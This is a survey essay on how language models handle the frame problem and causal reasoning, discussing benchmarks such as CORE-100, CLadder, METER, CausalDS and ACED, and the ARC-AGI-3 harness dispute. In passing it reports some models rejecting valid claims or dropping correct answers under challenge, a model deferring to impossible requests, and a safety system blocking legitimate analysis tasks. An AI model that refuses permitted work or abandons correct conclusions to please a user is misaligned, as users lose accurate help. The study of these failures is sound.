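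Language models learned everyday facts from text, which is a strong reply to anyone who thought that machines could never acquire them. Nobody had to type in a list of the banal things that Dennett says a person must know to make a midnight snack, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. But Dreyfus worried mainly about using the right fact when nobody has pointed to it, and a multiple-choice question already narrows down which facts matter. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) has the same limitation, because it restates the frame problem as a prompt, and whoever writes a prompt has already chosen which facts to mention.

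### The car wash test

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, where some commenters raised the frame problem.

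*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correct answer is also weak evidence of understanding. A model might answer "drive" because it has accounted for the need to have the car there, or because it usually answers "drive" to such questions. One can tell these apart by asking about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. The distance is the same, but the car no longer needs to be there, so walking is fine.

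Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the answer. Five people rated each version, and ten models chose between two actions seven times per version. The table gives the share of choices for the action that the hidden constraint would require, such as driving.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Difference in points |
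|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. A model that always answered "drive" would score 100% in the first column but have a difference of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it often acted on constraints that did not. The comparison favors the human raters, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters mostly agreed.

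Models still did worst when an object had to be at the destination, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. On average, models recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

A further experiment varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. Six of the seven models tested favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. At every distance, they favoured driving somewhat more for the car wash than for the coffee shop, as if needing the car were one consideration to weigh against a short walk. But the car has to be there to be washed, so the distance shouldn't matter. Li and colleagues measured only which answer each model initially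 assigned a higher probability, without letting it reason first.

### Irrelevant numbers and unclear requests

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, hid impossible tasks among irrelevant numbers. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items, with tasks such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. A model passes if it identifies the problem and does not go on to produce a plan. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and the weakest scored 8.8%. Models failed more often when the question contained more numbers.

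These scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that had fooled a strong model. They argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Their evidence comes from four models, and only from cases in which the model had noticed the problem but gone ahead. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact by itself, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of those cases. This is hardly surprising, since the models had already noticed the problem, and it doesn't show what they knew in the cases where they noticed nothing.

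The surrounding text can also greatly affect a model's answers. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly all 100 times when given a short set of instructions for structuring its reasoning. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

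Neither CORE-100 nor SaliTrap measures whether a system can tell when to ask for clarification of a genuinely ambiguous request. If someone with two favourite restaurants asks an assistant to "book the usual table", the assistant should probably ask which one. CORE-100 excludes scenarios where both actions are acceptable, and every SaliTrap item contains an impossible task.

### Which failures support the philosophers

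Many of these failures are ordinary errors. A model may lack a fact, such as that slotted spoons leak. On 44% of the SaliTrap items, the model GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the request anyway. It had found the relevant fact, so its failure was more like deference to the user. A single mistake about a car wash is also weak evidence for Dreyfus's view, since people also make simple mistakes, such as locking their keys in their cars.

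The failed repairs resemble what happened to Dennett's designers. Li and colleagues tried three prompts meant to make four models think about necessary conditions or steps. Only one of the twelve prompt-model combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell when a constraint applied, and the gain was small. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most salient resource was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 act on absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, with almost no change when the constraints were real. Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling models to check whether a task is possible, but they did not test whether the same instruction makes models treat possible tasks as impossible.

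Another result bears on Smith's idea of judgment. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers and gave it notes on the hidden constraint in each scenario. When it graded versions without the constraint using the same notes, which no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With neutral notes it made no mistakes. The misleading notes partly explain the errors, but a good human grader would probably have noticed that the notes didn't fit the question.

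DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, was slightly more selective than the human raters on CORE-100, which is evidence against the claim that a trained network cannot track relevance at all. Dreyfus would object, with some justification, that a short story with two labelled options is another micro-world. The same objection applies to the failures, so neither this result nor the failures are strong evidence about open-ended work.

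A better test would give an agent a realistic task with a faulty description and no hint of the fault. In the drug example, adjusting for severity was correct if doctors recorded it before treatment and misleading if they recorded it afterwards. An examiner could give the agent the patient records, call severity a "baseline" measurement, and leave the true dates in another file. An agent that only calculates would adjust for severity and recommend the drug, whereas one with something like Smith's judgment would check when the doctors made their assessments.

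## Do current models infer causes or recall them?

A language model can answer a causal question correctly because it remembers the fact, because the wording hints at the answer, or because it has worked the answer out from the information supplied. A score on ordinary questions doesn't show which of these happened, which is one reason the causal parrots argument persists despite several years of rising scores. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by changing the names in a question, its facts or its causal graph, and checking whether the answer changes when it should.

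### One question in several versions

Suppose the table from the drug example described a soft drink called UltraSugar, with poor health in place of severe disease. Drinkers do worse than non-drinkers overall, but better within each health group. As with the drug, the drink helps if poor health led people to buy it, and does harm if the drink caused the poor health.

An examiner can rename the drink HealthPlus, or keep the name and reverse the arrow between drinking and poor health. Different ways of answering then produce different patterns:

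| How the system answers | UltraSugar, poor health came first | HealthPlus, poor health came first | UltraSugar, drink caused poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by what the name suggests | Harms | Helps | Harms |
| Compares the two overall rates | Harms | Harms | Harms |
| Always adjusts for health | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Works it out from the graph | Helps | Helps | Harms |

The first version contradicts common knowledge, so a system that relies on the name gets it wrong. The other two shortcuts give the same answer whatever the graph, so only changing the graph is sure to detect both. An examiner who used only the last version would learn very little, because three of the four methods get it right.

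Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, ran a simpler test with the same two brand names. They paired each name with data in which the drink was beneficial and with data in which it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but called the drink beneficial all four times. All three models were therefore right in two cases out of four. These models are old by now, but the result shows that a model can pass a renaming test and still misread the data.

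Another approach is to invent the whole vocabulary. In one problem from *Think Fast* (2026), a substance called Dextranol becomes active when Rexvultane is toxic, unless another nutrient blocks the effect. Rexvultane is dormant, and the task is to find the one change that would make Dextranol active. Harder problems require working backwards through up to 15 steps. The substances don't exist and the prompt contains every rule, so no textbook contains the answers. A system could still learn how a puzzle generator tends to build its puzzles, and this has become a serious problem for the best-known benchmark in the field.

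### The first benchmarks

In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the names of two variables and asked which caused the other. On a benchmark of more than a hundred pairs, from fields such as physics, biology and soil science, the best accuracy was 97%. Programs that analysed measurements of the variables had reached 83%. The language models saw only the names, so they can't have inferred the direction from the measurements. Accuracy was also high on datasets published after the models' training ended, which is good evidence that they weren't relying on memorised benchmark answers. But a new dataset can include a well-known relationship, such as the one between altitude and temperature, which the models could have learned from other text in their training data.

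The same paper includes a conversation in which GPT-4 advises the owner of a toy shop. Sales rose from $10,000 in November to $13,000 in December, after the owner bought a new ad. GPT-4 pointed out that the holidays might explain the rise, and suggested splitting the audience in February and showing each group a different ad. The owner then showed the old ad to newspaper readers, which brought in $4,500, and the new one to people online, which brought in $6,000. GPT-4 subtracted the new ad's extra cost of $1,000 and recommended keeping the new ad. It missed that this comparison was also confounded, because newspaper readers and people online may differ in number and in how much they buy.

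Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in the same year to test whether models can reason without relying on known facts. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and calculates the answer to a yes-or-no question about it. The questions cover all three levels of the ladder of causation. Some stories use nonsense words, and others use causes that defy common sense. Yu and Zhou report in *Caliper* (2026) that GPT-4 got 62% right and LLaMA-1 got 44%.

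Corr2Cause, also from Jin's group, starts from correlations alone. For example, suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and that no relevant variable is hidden. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because they would correlate with each other if they shared a cause or were linked by a chain through C. Common sense about A, B and C doesn't help. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) describes Corr2Cause's aim as isolating causal inference from the retrieval of common knowledge.

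"Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models: Reality or Mirage?", by Haoang Chi and colleagues (2024), tried a different defence against memorisation, using questions built from news articles published after the models' training data ended. It concluded that the models were capable only of "level-1" causal reasoning, which here means drawing on causal knowledge stored during training, not the lowest level of Pearl's ladder. Using new articles prevents a model from recalling the particular events, but it can still draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that storms cause flight cancellations.

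### A benchmark that a random forest can pass

CLadder has since supplied data for more than 20 other evaluations of language models, and recent reasoning models regularly get over 90% of its questions right. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that these scores do not establish that the models reason causally. They trained a random forest, a fairly simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it reached 87% accuracy.

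The forest could do this because CLadder's generator leaves patterns in its questions. In many questions about average effects, comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" gives the answer. The generator can keep producing new questions, but they have the same patterns.

Clarke and colleagues then generated 9,866 new questions and deleted the background and the description of the causal graph. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In other versions they deleted probabilities that the calculation requires, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning should have dropped to 50%.

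This is too strong. In one CLadder story, the alarm has a 42% chance of ringing for people who don't drink coffee and a 66% chance for those who do. A statistician who had to answer yes or no without the graph would say that coffee raises the chance, because that is her best guess. If such guesses are usually right, she will also score well above 50%. The small drop is therefore strong evidence that CLadder rarely requires the graph, but much weaker evidence that the models can't use one.

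Their experiments with single words are harder to dismiss. On one question that GPT-5.2 had always answered correctly, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about 0%. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting various unimportant words raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. Such changes would not affect anyone who was calculating the answer from the probabilities.

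Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. The random forest scored 79.1%, even though it had trained only on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably saw CLadder questions in training and learned the generator's patterns. But they acknowledge that the models can't be relying on the same patterns as the forest, because only the forest's carried over to CounterBench. The prompts also required one-word answers, which may partly explain why every model scored so close to 50%. The test would be worth repeating with models that write out their reasoning first.

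### Replacing the names

Yu and Zhou kept CLadder's graphs and numbers but replaced the variable names with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. They did the same with CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions about everyday events, and e-CARE, which tests commonsense causes. The nine larger models they tested range from Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max.

| | Original names | Placeholders | Drop in points |
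|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder interventions, five small models | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| CLadder interventions, nine larger models | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS, nine larger models | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE, nine larger models | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 |

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are the least informative, because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in these benchmarks with a placeholder. Suppose a question asks what would have happened if a man had drunk bleach instead of water. Replacing both drinks with placeholders removes the information needed to answer it, so a person would do badly too.

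CLadder is a fairer test, because each question supplies the numbers. One item concerns a drug and freckles:

| | Assigned the drug | Not assigned the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 59% | 18% |
| Has freckles | 29% | 30% |

Does taking the drug increase the chance of freckles? Patients choose whether to take it, so comparing takers with non-takers could mislead. But if assignment affects freckles only by changing who takes the drug, we can use assignment to estimate the drug's effect. Assignment raised the share of takers by 41 percentage points and lowered the share with freckles by one point. The drug therefore appears to lower the chance of freckles by 1/41, or about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no.

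Qwen2.5-14B answered no with a confidence of 0.995, then yes with a confidence of 0.527 when the question used placeholders. Yu and Zhou suggest that the model had relied on how implausible it is for a drug to cause freckles. That may be so, but the renamed question, as printed, asks about the chance of X₂, which replaces "treatment" instead of "freckles", so the model wasn't answering the same question. Another printed example changes "drinking coffee" to "X₂ coffee" but leaves "drink coffee" unchanged.

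Yu and Zhou argue that such damage can't be the main cause of the drop, because placeholders made almost no difference to questions about association or to questions that already used nonsense words. But the five models in that comparison averaged only 51% on the association questions with the original names. On the nonsense questions, one model always answered "no", another answered "yes" 92% of the time, and the rest scored near chance. When accuracy on yes-or-no questions is already about 50%, it has almost no room to fall. Familiar names probably do help these models, as the UltraSugar results also suggest, but seven points is not a reliable measure of how much.

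The main results come from models that had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average loss for the nine larger models. Yu and Zhou did not test the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Three questions about one passage

Most benchmarks use different stories for different levels of the ladder, so a lower score on counterfactuals may just mean that those stories were harder. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. In one passage, a blocked artery starves a patient's heart muscle of blood, and the damage grows over four hours without treatment. The questions ask what caused the lack of blood, what would happen if doctors opened the artery, and whether finding the blockage earlier would have reduced the damage.

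| | Cause in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2% | 78.2% | 62.1% |

From the first question to the third, people lost about five points and Gemini 3 Pro lost about twenty. The first question is easier than Pearl's level of association would suggest, because the passage usually contains the cause and the model only has to find it. But that can't explain the drop from the second question to the third, where the models also lost more than people did.

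Li and colleagues made recall unusually unhelpful by keeping a cause and its effect only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, without seeing the passage, all judged that the two had no inherent causal link. A model that relies on general knowledge should therefore do badly. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's errors about counterfactuals were answers that the passage doesn't support, compared with 29% of its errors about stated causes. For the heart patient, such an error would be to claim that opening the artery cuts mortality by 50%, a figure that is not in the passage. The model seems to have recalled or invented these answers instead of inferring them.

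Longer answers are harder still, at least by the standards of one paper. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) graded six models on open-ended answers to counterfactual questions. GPT-5.5 did best with a score of 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The models did better on science and technology than in other domains, perhaps because the mechanisms there are more stable. Answers in the other domains are also hard to grade. Historians, for example, disagree about what would have happened if a war had ended differently.

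### Finding the flaw and endorsing the claim

A model can identify a causal claim as weak and still accept it. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases, some with sound evidence and some with misleading evidence. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good answer rejects the claim that the ball causes the better scores and asks for a comparison of equally skilled players.

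On 1,000 such traps, Llama 3.3 70B identified the problem 91% of the time but reached a matching verdict in only 42% of cases. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 87% and 32%. When a model identified the problem but did not reach a matching verdict, its answer mentioned an issue such as confounding and then endorsed the claim.

Another experiment counted how often models accepted a correlation as proof that an action would work. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 17.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5%. That low rate is hard to reconcile with Claude's poor result on the other set of traps. One partial explanation may be that the right verdict was always to reject the claim, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Some models do reject too many claims. In a small test of 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected every bad claim, but Claude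 also rejected 40% of the good ones and GPT-5.2 rejected 10%.

Geng and colleagues also challenged the models' first answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96.7% correct to 27.3%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 98.0% to 61.5%. GPT-5.2 barely changed (87.8% to 84.5%), and GPT-3.5 improved from 61.8% to 87.2%. Working out the right answer and abandoning it when someone objects is a different problem from never working it out, but the difference may not matter to a person relying on the model's advice.

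### From stories to data

Analysing real data requires deciding what to calculate as well as calculating it. Du and colleagues tested ten models on 75 datasets containing traps such as Simpson's paradox. The easiest version of a question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of points that a good analysis should include.

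OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall, with 40.7% of the points when it read the raw data directly and 43.0% when it wrote code. Writing code helped GPT-4.1 more, raising its score from 25.2% to 37.3%, but Mistral 7B fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, partly because its code often failed. Hints mattered more than code did. Without code, o4-mini got 60.7% of the points on the easiest versions and 17.8% on the hardest. With code, it got 32.8% on the hardest. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

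*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses 139 real datasets from published research and textbooks, and grades the plan of each analysis separately from the resulting number. The baseline, described only as a state-of-the-art language model, named the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got the whole plan right in only 38%.

To illustrate the gap between those figures, suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80 on a test. Comparing students just above 80 with those just below is a good strategy, because the two groups should be very similar. A complete plan also has to specify the test score, the cutoff, the outcome and any variables to control for. Controlling for how many hours students worked during their degree may remove part of the scholarship's effect, since the money lets them work less. A model could have learned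 to choose the strategy from textbooks, which often name such strategies, but it has to work out the details from the case itself. The model may even have read some of the original studies in training, which would make the 38% less impressive.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) reports the most recent results. It generated new causal models, turned each into a story and a table of data, and gave agents a computer to analyse them. Some questions could not be answered from the story and data, and the right response was to decline. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, averaged over three runs. It covers the tasks with definite right answers, including those where the agent should decline.

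| | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

The realistic exam has only about 34 tasks of this kind, so each is worth about three points and small differences in score mean little. Claude Fable 5.1 lost points on this exam because its provider's safety system blocked some tasks. The hard exam has about 100 such tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on it is too large to dismiss.

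All twelve agents in the study recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but the stories describe each arrow in words. The hard part was working out what could be concluded from the graph. In one story, farmers irrigate if they get a large enough subsidy and their subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion, and so does impermeable soil, but nobody has measured the soil. The subsidy can't be used in the same way as assignment in the freckles question, because farms with impermeable soil never irrigate. The data therefore don't show what irrigation would do to those farms, and the average effect across all farms can't be determined without a further assumption.

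The most common reasoning error in CausalDS was claiming an answer in situations like this, usually ones involving a variable like the subsidy. CLadder's answer to the freckles question depends on a similar step, because it assumes that the people whose behaviour changed with assignment are typical of everyone. A model trained on CLadder would therefore have learned a step that often loses marks in CausalDS.

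Even agents that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. They were also overconfident. Their 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more than 5% of the time, mostly because the intervals were too narrow rather than in the wrong place. GPT-6 Astra had the same weakness and came fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

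Recall is an unlikely explanation for Astra's results. The causal models were new, and the answers depended on a graph and data that the agent had to analyse. Some of the stories included familiar pairs of causes and effects, but Leban and colleagues report that results were stable when they changed only the names and story. But they have published the generator's code and the answers to the realistic exam, and CLadder's history suggests that future models may do better on CausalDS partly by learning how its generator works.

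### What improves the results

Pearl's approach suggests making the model write down the graph before it answers, but this only helps if the model can calculate with the graph. Yu and Zhou tried it with five small models, asking each to list the arrows, state the intervention and then answer. The accuracy gap between ordinary names and placeholders shrank from 7.0 points to 3.8, but only because accuracy fell more with ordinary names (from 62.6% to 57.2%) than with placeholders (from 55.6% to 53.4%).

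Worked examples helped one of the five models, Qwen2.5-14B. After it saw five solved problems with ordinary names, its score on problems with placeholders rose from 58.4% to 72.2%. It may have learned a method from the examples, or just the habit of comparing the first two percentages, which would also apply when the names change.

On METER, showing models which sentences contained the evidence raised accuracy by 3 points on questions about causes, 2.5 on those about interventions and 4.6 on those about counterfactuals. Training models to reason at length appears to help more. The version of Qwen3-Next trained this way scored 70.6% on the counterfactual questions, while the ordinary version scored 64.5%.

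Training on causal questions produces the largest gains, but also the hardest to interpret. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models that had probably never seen CLadder and initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 practice questions and 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved at about the same rate as one with 32 billion. If the models were learning to reason about causes, one would expect the larger one to learn faster.

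A better check is to train on one kind of problem and test on others. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* does this by training on UniCo, a collection of questions generated from simulated causal models. Leban and colleagues describe the questions as a mixture of symbols, code and stories, including some with no determinate answer. The paper then tests on seven other benchmarks, including Corr2Cause, CounterBench and a set of everyday causal judgments. This variety matters because improvement on CounterBench alone would be weak evidence of transfer if surface patterns from CLadder are enough for the random forest to score 79.1% on it. The same patterns would be much less useful for everyday judgments, which have no percentages to compare.

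### Pearl's 2023 predictions

Pearl was right to withdraw the ladder's restrictions for systems trained on text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answer most of METER's questions about interventions and counterfactuals correctly, though they do worse on them than on questions about stated causes. Recall probably doesn't explain most of those answers, given how Li and colleagues chose the passages.

Pearl also claimed that a language model has no causal model into which it can fit new knowledge, but this claim has held up less well. The agents in CausalDS read about an unfamiliar system, recovered its causal graph and used it to analyse new data. The agents may not keep the graph after the task, so this is not the lasting knowledge of the world that Pearl had in mind. Still, GPT-6 Astra did not need the prompting that Pearl had to give ChatGPT on each new problem.

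In 2024, Pearl added that models fall back on a mixture of other people's opinions when a question matches nothing they have read. This describes GPT-4o's verdicts on UltraSugar and many of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on METER quite well. It doesn't fit the strongest agents in CausalDS, whose typical mistake was to draw a conclusion the graph didn't support.

Pearl also doubted that a system that learns by trial and error could work out the effect of doing two things together from having done each separately. None of these benchmarks tests learning by trial and error. In nearly all of them, people have chosen the variables and collected the data before the model starts.

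## Can they find causes by experiment and plan in new domains?

Analysing data and deciding which data to collect are different skills. An agent that can act on a system has to choose what to try, keep track of what happened, and notice when the results still fit more than one explanation. It could answer every question about a finished dataset and still fail to find a cause by experiment, because it never runs the test that would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

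### Blocks on a machine

Psychologists study this skill in children with a machine that turns on when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. Suppose someone puts blocks A and B on the machine and it turns on. At least four rules could explain this:

| Test | A suffices | B suffices | Either suffices | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | On | On | On | On |
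| A alone | On | Off | On | Off |
| B alone | Off | On | On | Off |

Repeating the first test would not help, because all four rules predict the same result. Testing A alone separates "A suffices" from "A and B are both needed", and then testing B alone leaves only one of the four rules.

In an example from *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), an agent has five blocks, some of which are "blickets" that can activate a machine. It tries A alone and B alone, and nothing happens. It puts both on, and the machine turns on. Then it removes A, and the machine turns off. If the agent knows that the machine needs either any one blicket or all of them, the first three tests are enough to identify the rule and the blickets, without testing the other three blocks. The fourth test only repeats the second. Every agent in the study solved simple problems like this in every run, so the paper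 uses them as a baseline for harder ones, in which an agent has to reconsider what kinds of rule are possible.

People often choose uninformative tests. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule. Many guessed that each number had to be two more than the last, and tried more sequences of that kind. These all fit, because the rule was only that the numbers increase. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts Wason's task and the blicket machine to test whether language models have the same bias. The model writes down its current guess as it goes, and the paper compares how many of its tests conflict with that guess and how many agree with it.

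That ratio is only a rough guide to good experimenting. If a model guesses that A suffices, testing A alone is a test that fits the guess, but it is also the test that could refute it. A better measure would be how many of the remaining rules each test could rule out.

Children are a useful but imperfect comparison for agents. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children performed about 12 actions on average, whether the machine needed one blicket or several. They showed some ability to find the blickets from evidence they had produced themselves, but made mistakes. The experimenters did not ask them to name the type of rule, because it is hard to get a meaningful answer from a child. Agents usually have to name it, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

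### Repairing a broken system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of systems larger than a machine with five blocks, such as a greenhouse or a data centre whose output has dropped. The agent gets a report listing about 25 controls and 26 signals, and it may run 15 experiments before it recommends a repair. In each experiment, it either records 400 units as they currently run or sets controls to values it chooses on a fresh batch of 400. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assign each control's causal role at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little.

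A simulator then calculates how much of the possible improvement the repair achieves:

score = (result with the agent's repair − result with no repair) / (result with the best repair − result with no repair)

If a greenhouse produces 60 boxes a day without a repair and 100 with the best one, a repair that brings it to 94 scores 34/40, or 0.85, which is below the pass mark of 0.9. For the case to be accepted, the agent must reach the pass mark and also give a mostly correct account of the mechanism, including which signals merely correlate with the output.

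Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 43% of the 54 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. These figures come from each model's first run:

| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a relevant control by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 67% | 57% |
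| Tested it in the helpful direction too | 89% | 87% | 44% | 59% | 54% |
| Ran a working repair | 50% | 44% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| Recommended a working repair | 50% | 50% | 39% | 15% | 2% |
| Passed on both repair and explanation | 41% | 43% | 17% | 4% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered but often missed the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the relevant controls in the direction that helps. In some cases, the passive data suggest turning a control down when the repair requires turning it up, so an agent that relies on the correlation will never see the benefit.

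All the models did badly when the output had dropped for two independent reasons. Suppose a fungus reduces a greenhouse's output by 20 boxes a day and a faulty heater reduces it by another 20. An agent that repairs only the heater will score 0.5. No model repaired more than 6% of such cases, or more than 6% of cases in which a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another. But when two controls worked mainly in combination, GPT-6 Astra found the repair 61% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 3%. Pearl had doubted that a trial-and-error learner could infer the effect of doing two things together from having done each separately. These agents could test the combination directly, provided they thought to try it.

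Chen and colleagues compare the agents with scripted procedures rather than with people. A script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them repaired 51% of the cases, while GPT-6 Astra repaired 53%. The script had some advantages, since it kept all its data in memory while the agents relied on notes and code. But it explained the mechanisms poorly, whereas about four in five of Astra's successful repairs came with an adequate explanation. Even so, a repair rate of about 50% is not much evidence of causal reasoning if a script this simple can achieve it.

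Some of the failures were due to memory. When GPT-6 Astra was given the whole history of its investigation, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve, but its results varied so much (from 22% to 43% across three runs on the same cases) that a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

A second part of the benchmark specifies the causal question or decision, so the agent mainly has to collect and interpret evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90% of these tasks right, although it almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got between 41% and 77% of them right, depending on how the researchers organised its work. This supports the idea that deciding what to investigate is a separate skill from collecting and interpreting evidence. The gap between Gemini's two results probably exaggerates the difference between these skills, because Gemini got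 58% of a similar set of tasks right by guessing without any data.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things and seeing what changes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments.

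The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline. For each level the agent completes, it is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An agent could therefore complete every level and still score only 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to discourage brute force. Thinking is free, because only actions that change the game count.

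People solved every environment, but that does not mean an average person scores 100%. The Decoder reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead describes the baseline as the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Whether a model has passed "the human level" depends heavily on which of these baselines is used.

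At launch in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a revision of ARC Prize's paper. In the original version, the top score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another.

### The dispute over the harness

The two sets of conditions used different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a task. A harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its actions, and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own context management. For Astra, this preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations (compaction).

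In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders had objected to the original setup in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Retaining the reasoning and adding compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

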